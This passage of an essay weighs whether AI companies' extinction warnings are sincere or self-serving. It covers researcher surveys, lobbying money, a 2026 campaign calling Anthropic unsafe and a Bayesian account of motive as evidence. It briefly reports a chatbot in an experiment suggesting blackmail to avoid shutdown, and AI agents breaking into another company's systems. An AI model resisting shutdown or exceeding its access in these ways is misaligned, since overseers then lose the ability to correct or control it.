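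People without shares in AI companies also fear AI, which makes the critics' case much weaker. In 2023, AI Impacts conducted the largest survey on the future of AI, of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences and journals. Half of them put the chance of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 5 percent or more.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects objections to the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main scientific society for AI, read the questions and declined to take part. Some questions told respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine able to outperform people at every task, and Dietterich said that almost any answer to these could be used to support alarming conclusions. He is right that the assumption matters, because someone who sees a 5 percent chance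 of disaster if such machines exist, and a 50 percent chance that anyone will build them, puts the overall risk at 2.5 percent.

However, the survey also had a question about extinction without that assumption, and the median answer was again 5 percent. Dietterich also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis, which is harder to answer because they weren't asked to justify their numbers. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and later regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how AI would kill everyone.

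About 20,000 researchers were invited, so roughly one in seven replied. If sceptics tended to refuse, as Dietterich did, the published figure is too high. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, added that the survey left out the leading conferences on AI ethics, where concern about present harms is strongest. AI Impacts has also received money from organizations that campaign about existential risk. Katja Grace, its lead researcher, replied that she had written one of the best articles on the arguments against expecting AI to destroy humanity.

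A smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), allows a rough comparison by job. Field emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience and got 111 replies. Of those who replied, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which is reasonable, since a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention.

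On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means strong agreement that the risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people working in industry 3.57. If the warnings were advertising, we would expect more alarm in industry than in universities, but this sample shows slightly less. However, it included only about 18 people from industry and 10 safety researchers, and most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme in Cambridge to which Field also belonged. Safety researchers also have an interest, because their jobs depend on other people taking the danger seriously, and it is unclear whether studying the subject alarmed them or they chose it because they were already alarmed.

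Several of the most prominent people who warn about AI have no AI company to promote. Yoshua Bengio, for example, stayed in academia. He and Stuart Russell both signed the October 2025 call to ban superintelligence. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reports that Russell also warned of an AI bubble in which inflated expectations could collapse. Someone trying to raise those expectations would be unlikely to give that warning.

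### Money on the other side

Commercial interest could influence Huang's reassurances as well as Amodei's warnings. Huang's company, Nvidia, makes most of the chips used to train large models, so a pause would reduce its sales. Meta's leaders did not sign the 2023 statement, and Mobile World Live's *Tech leaders warn of AI extinction threat* noted that their absence matched the company's message that the fears were overblown. LeCun worked for Meta when he called Amodei "intellectually dishonest" for warning about AGI while building it.

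People who oppose strict rules have also spent heavily. Silicon Valley executives and investors put more than $100 million into one super PAC, according to *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC* by the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on the other side. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Sacks, who blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's mood, has started his own super PAC.

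Safety campaigners have money and incentives too. The Inquirer describes an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley that required online video creators to devote 60 percent of their output to AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute has paid for 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI's own YouTube channel received about 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, while one video it paid another creator to make got 1.6 million.

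Paying to spread a message doesn't make it false, but competing for views can distort it, whatever the person spreading it believes. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. After the video flopped, he replaced "blackmail" in the title with the more frightening "murder", using a detail from deep in the research paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

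The campaigns also have ties to a company they might need to criticize. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the safety movement's most influential donors, invested early in Anthropic. Kokotajlo denies that campaigners raise the alarm to help the laboratories, but he sees a real risk that many are "too cozy" with the laboratories and reluctant to propose measures that would hurt them much.

### "Not a safe AI company"

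On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a short attack on the company titled "MisAnthropic", which concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Its main charge, as reported in The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), is that Anthropic is racing to be first with self-improving AI while warning that such systems could escape human control and put too much power in a few hands. It also accuses the company of using an image of safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its commitments and lobbying for "self-serving regulation".

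Max Tegmark, who signed the statement, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning about extinction in public while boasting to investors in private that self-improvement was their "competitive advantage". The contradiction he describes is real, but the boast was public if he meant the one in the securities filing. The statement's word "quietly" is also questionable, because Anthropic published its revised safety policy.

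The signers had little else in common. Exame's *A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura* (2026) lists Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and Guillaume Verdon, a leading voice of the movement to develop AI as fast as possible. Pinker doubts that superintelligence makes sense, while Tegmark fears it. They and Verdon could all sign because the charge is inconsistency. The passage about losing control only reports what Anthropic says, so signers didn't have to agree with it.

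Two signers, Thomas Wolf and Igor Babuschkin, co-founded AI companies, Hugging Face and Musk's xAI respectively. Their signatures are therefore weaker evidence than those of people with nothing to gain from Anthropic's embarrassment. Exame also points out that the statement is an accusation about the company's conduct, not a test of its models. The Center offered no measurement showing that Claude is more dangerous than its rivals, though readers could easily take "not a safe AI company" to mean that it is. Anthropic can point to some unusual restraints, including an independent trust that can elect most of its board even after the share sale.

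Criti-hype promotes AI as powerful by warning that it is dangerous, whereas the statement accuses Anthropic of marketing itself as cautious. AI Now Institute quotes its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, who said after the policy change in February that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. Rolfes thinks that the leading companies gain by presenting themselves as the safest bet for investors and suppliers. A company that markets itself as cautious needs the public to believe that the danger is real and that the company can manage it. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence made the danger more believable but damaged confidence that Anthropic could manage it.

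The statement had no visible effect on the sale. Mint reports that Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

### When a motive counts as evidence

Lovely argues that "conflicts alone aren't discrediting." Even if every accusation in this debate were true, and Amodei warned of extinction purely to raise the share price, AI would be exactly as dangerous as before. Whether a superintelligence would obey people depends on how it works, not on his motive for warning about it.

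A speaker's motive affects how much we learn from a warning because it can change how much likelier the speaker is to give the warning if it is true than if it is false. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that some danger is real. An independent scientist would warn about it 90 percent of the time if it were real and 20 percent of the time if it were not. The scientist's warning should raise the listener's estimate to 33 percent, because 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.18) is one third. An executive who profits from alarm would also warn 90 percent of the time if the danger were real, but 60 percent of the time if it were not. The executive's warning should raise the estimate only to about 14 percent.

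With a strong enough motive, the executive would warn whether or not the danger was real, so the listener's estimate should stay at 10 percent. It should not fall, as it does for people who conclude that AI must be harmless because its makers call it dangerous. Likewise, if Huang would say "0%" whatever the facts were, we learn almost nothing when he says it.

These numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to estimate. Albergotti, who has long experience weighing companies' claims, judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". An employee at a leading AI company told Lovely that, after very private talks with basically everyone relevant, they thought the concern was usually genuine. Such judgments can make the warnings only a little more credible, since sincere people can be wrong, and people more easily believe claims they profit from.

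A speaker's motives matter most when the audience has only the speaker's word, as when a company describes a model that nobody outside it has used. They matter much less when others can inspect the evidence. Hugging Face, for example, knew that OpenAI's agents had broken into its systems, so it did not have to take Altman's word for it.

A speaker's commercial interests matter when he proposes a remedy. Amodei could be right that AI threatens humanity and still prefer the rules that cost Anthropic least, so his forecast and his choice of auditor need separate checks.
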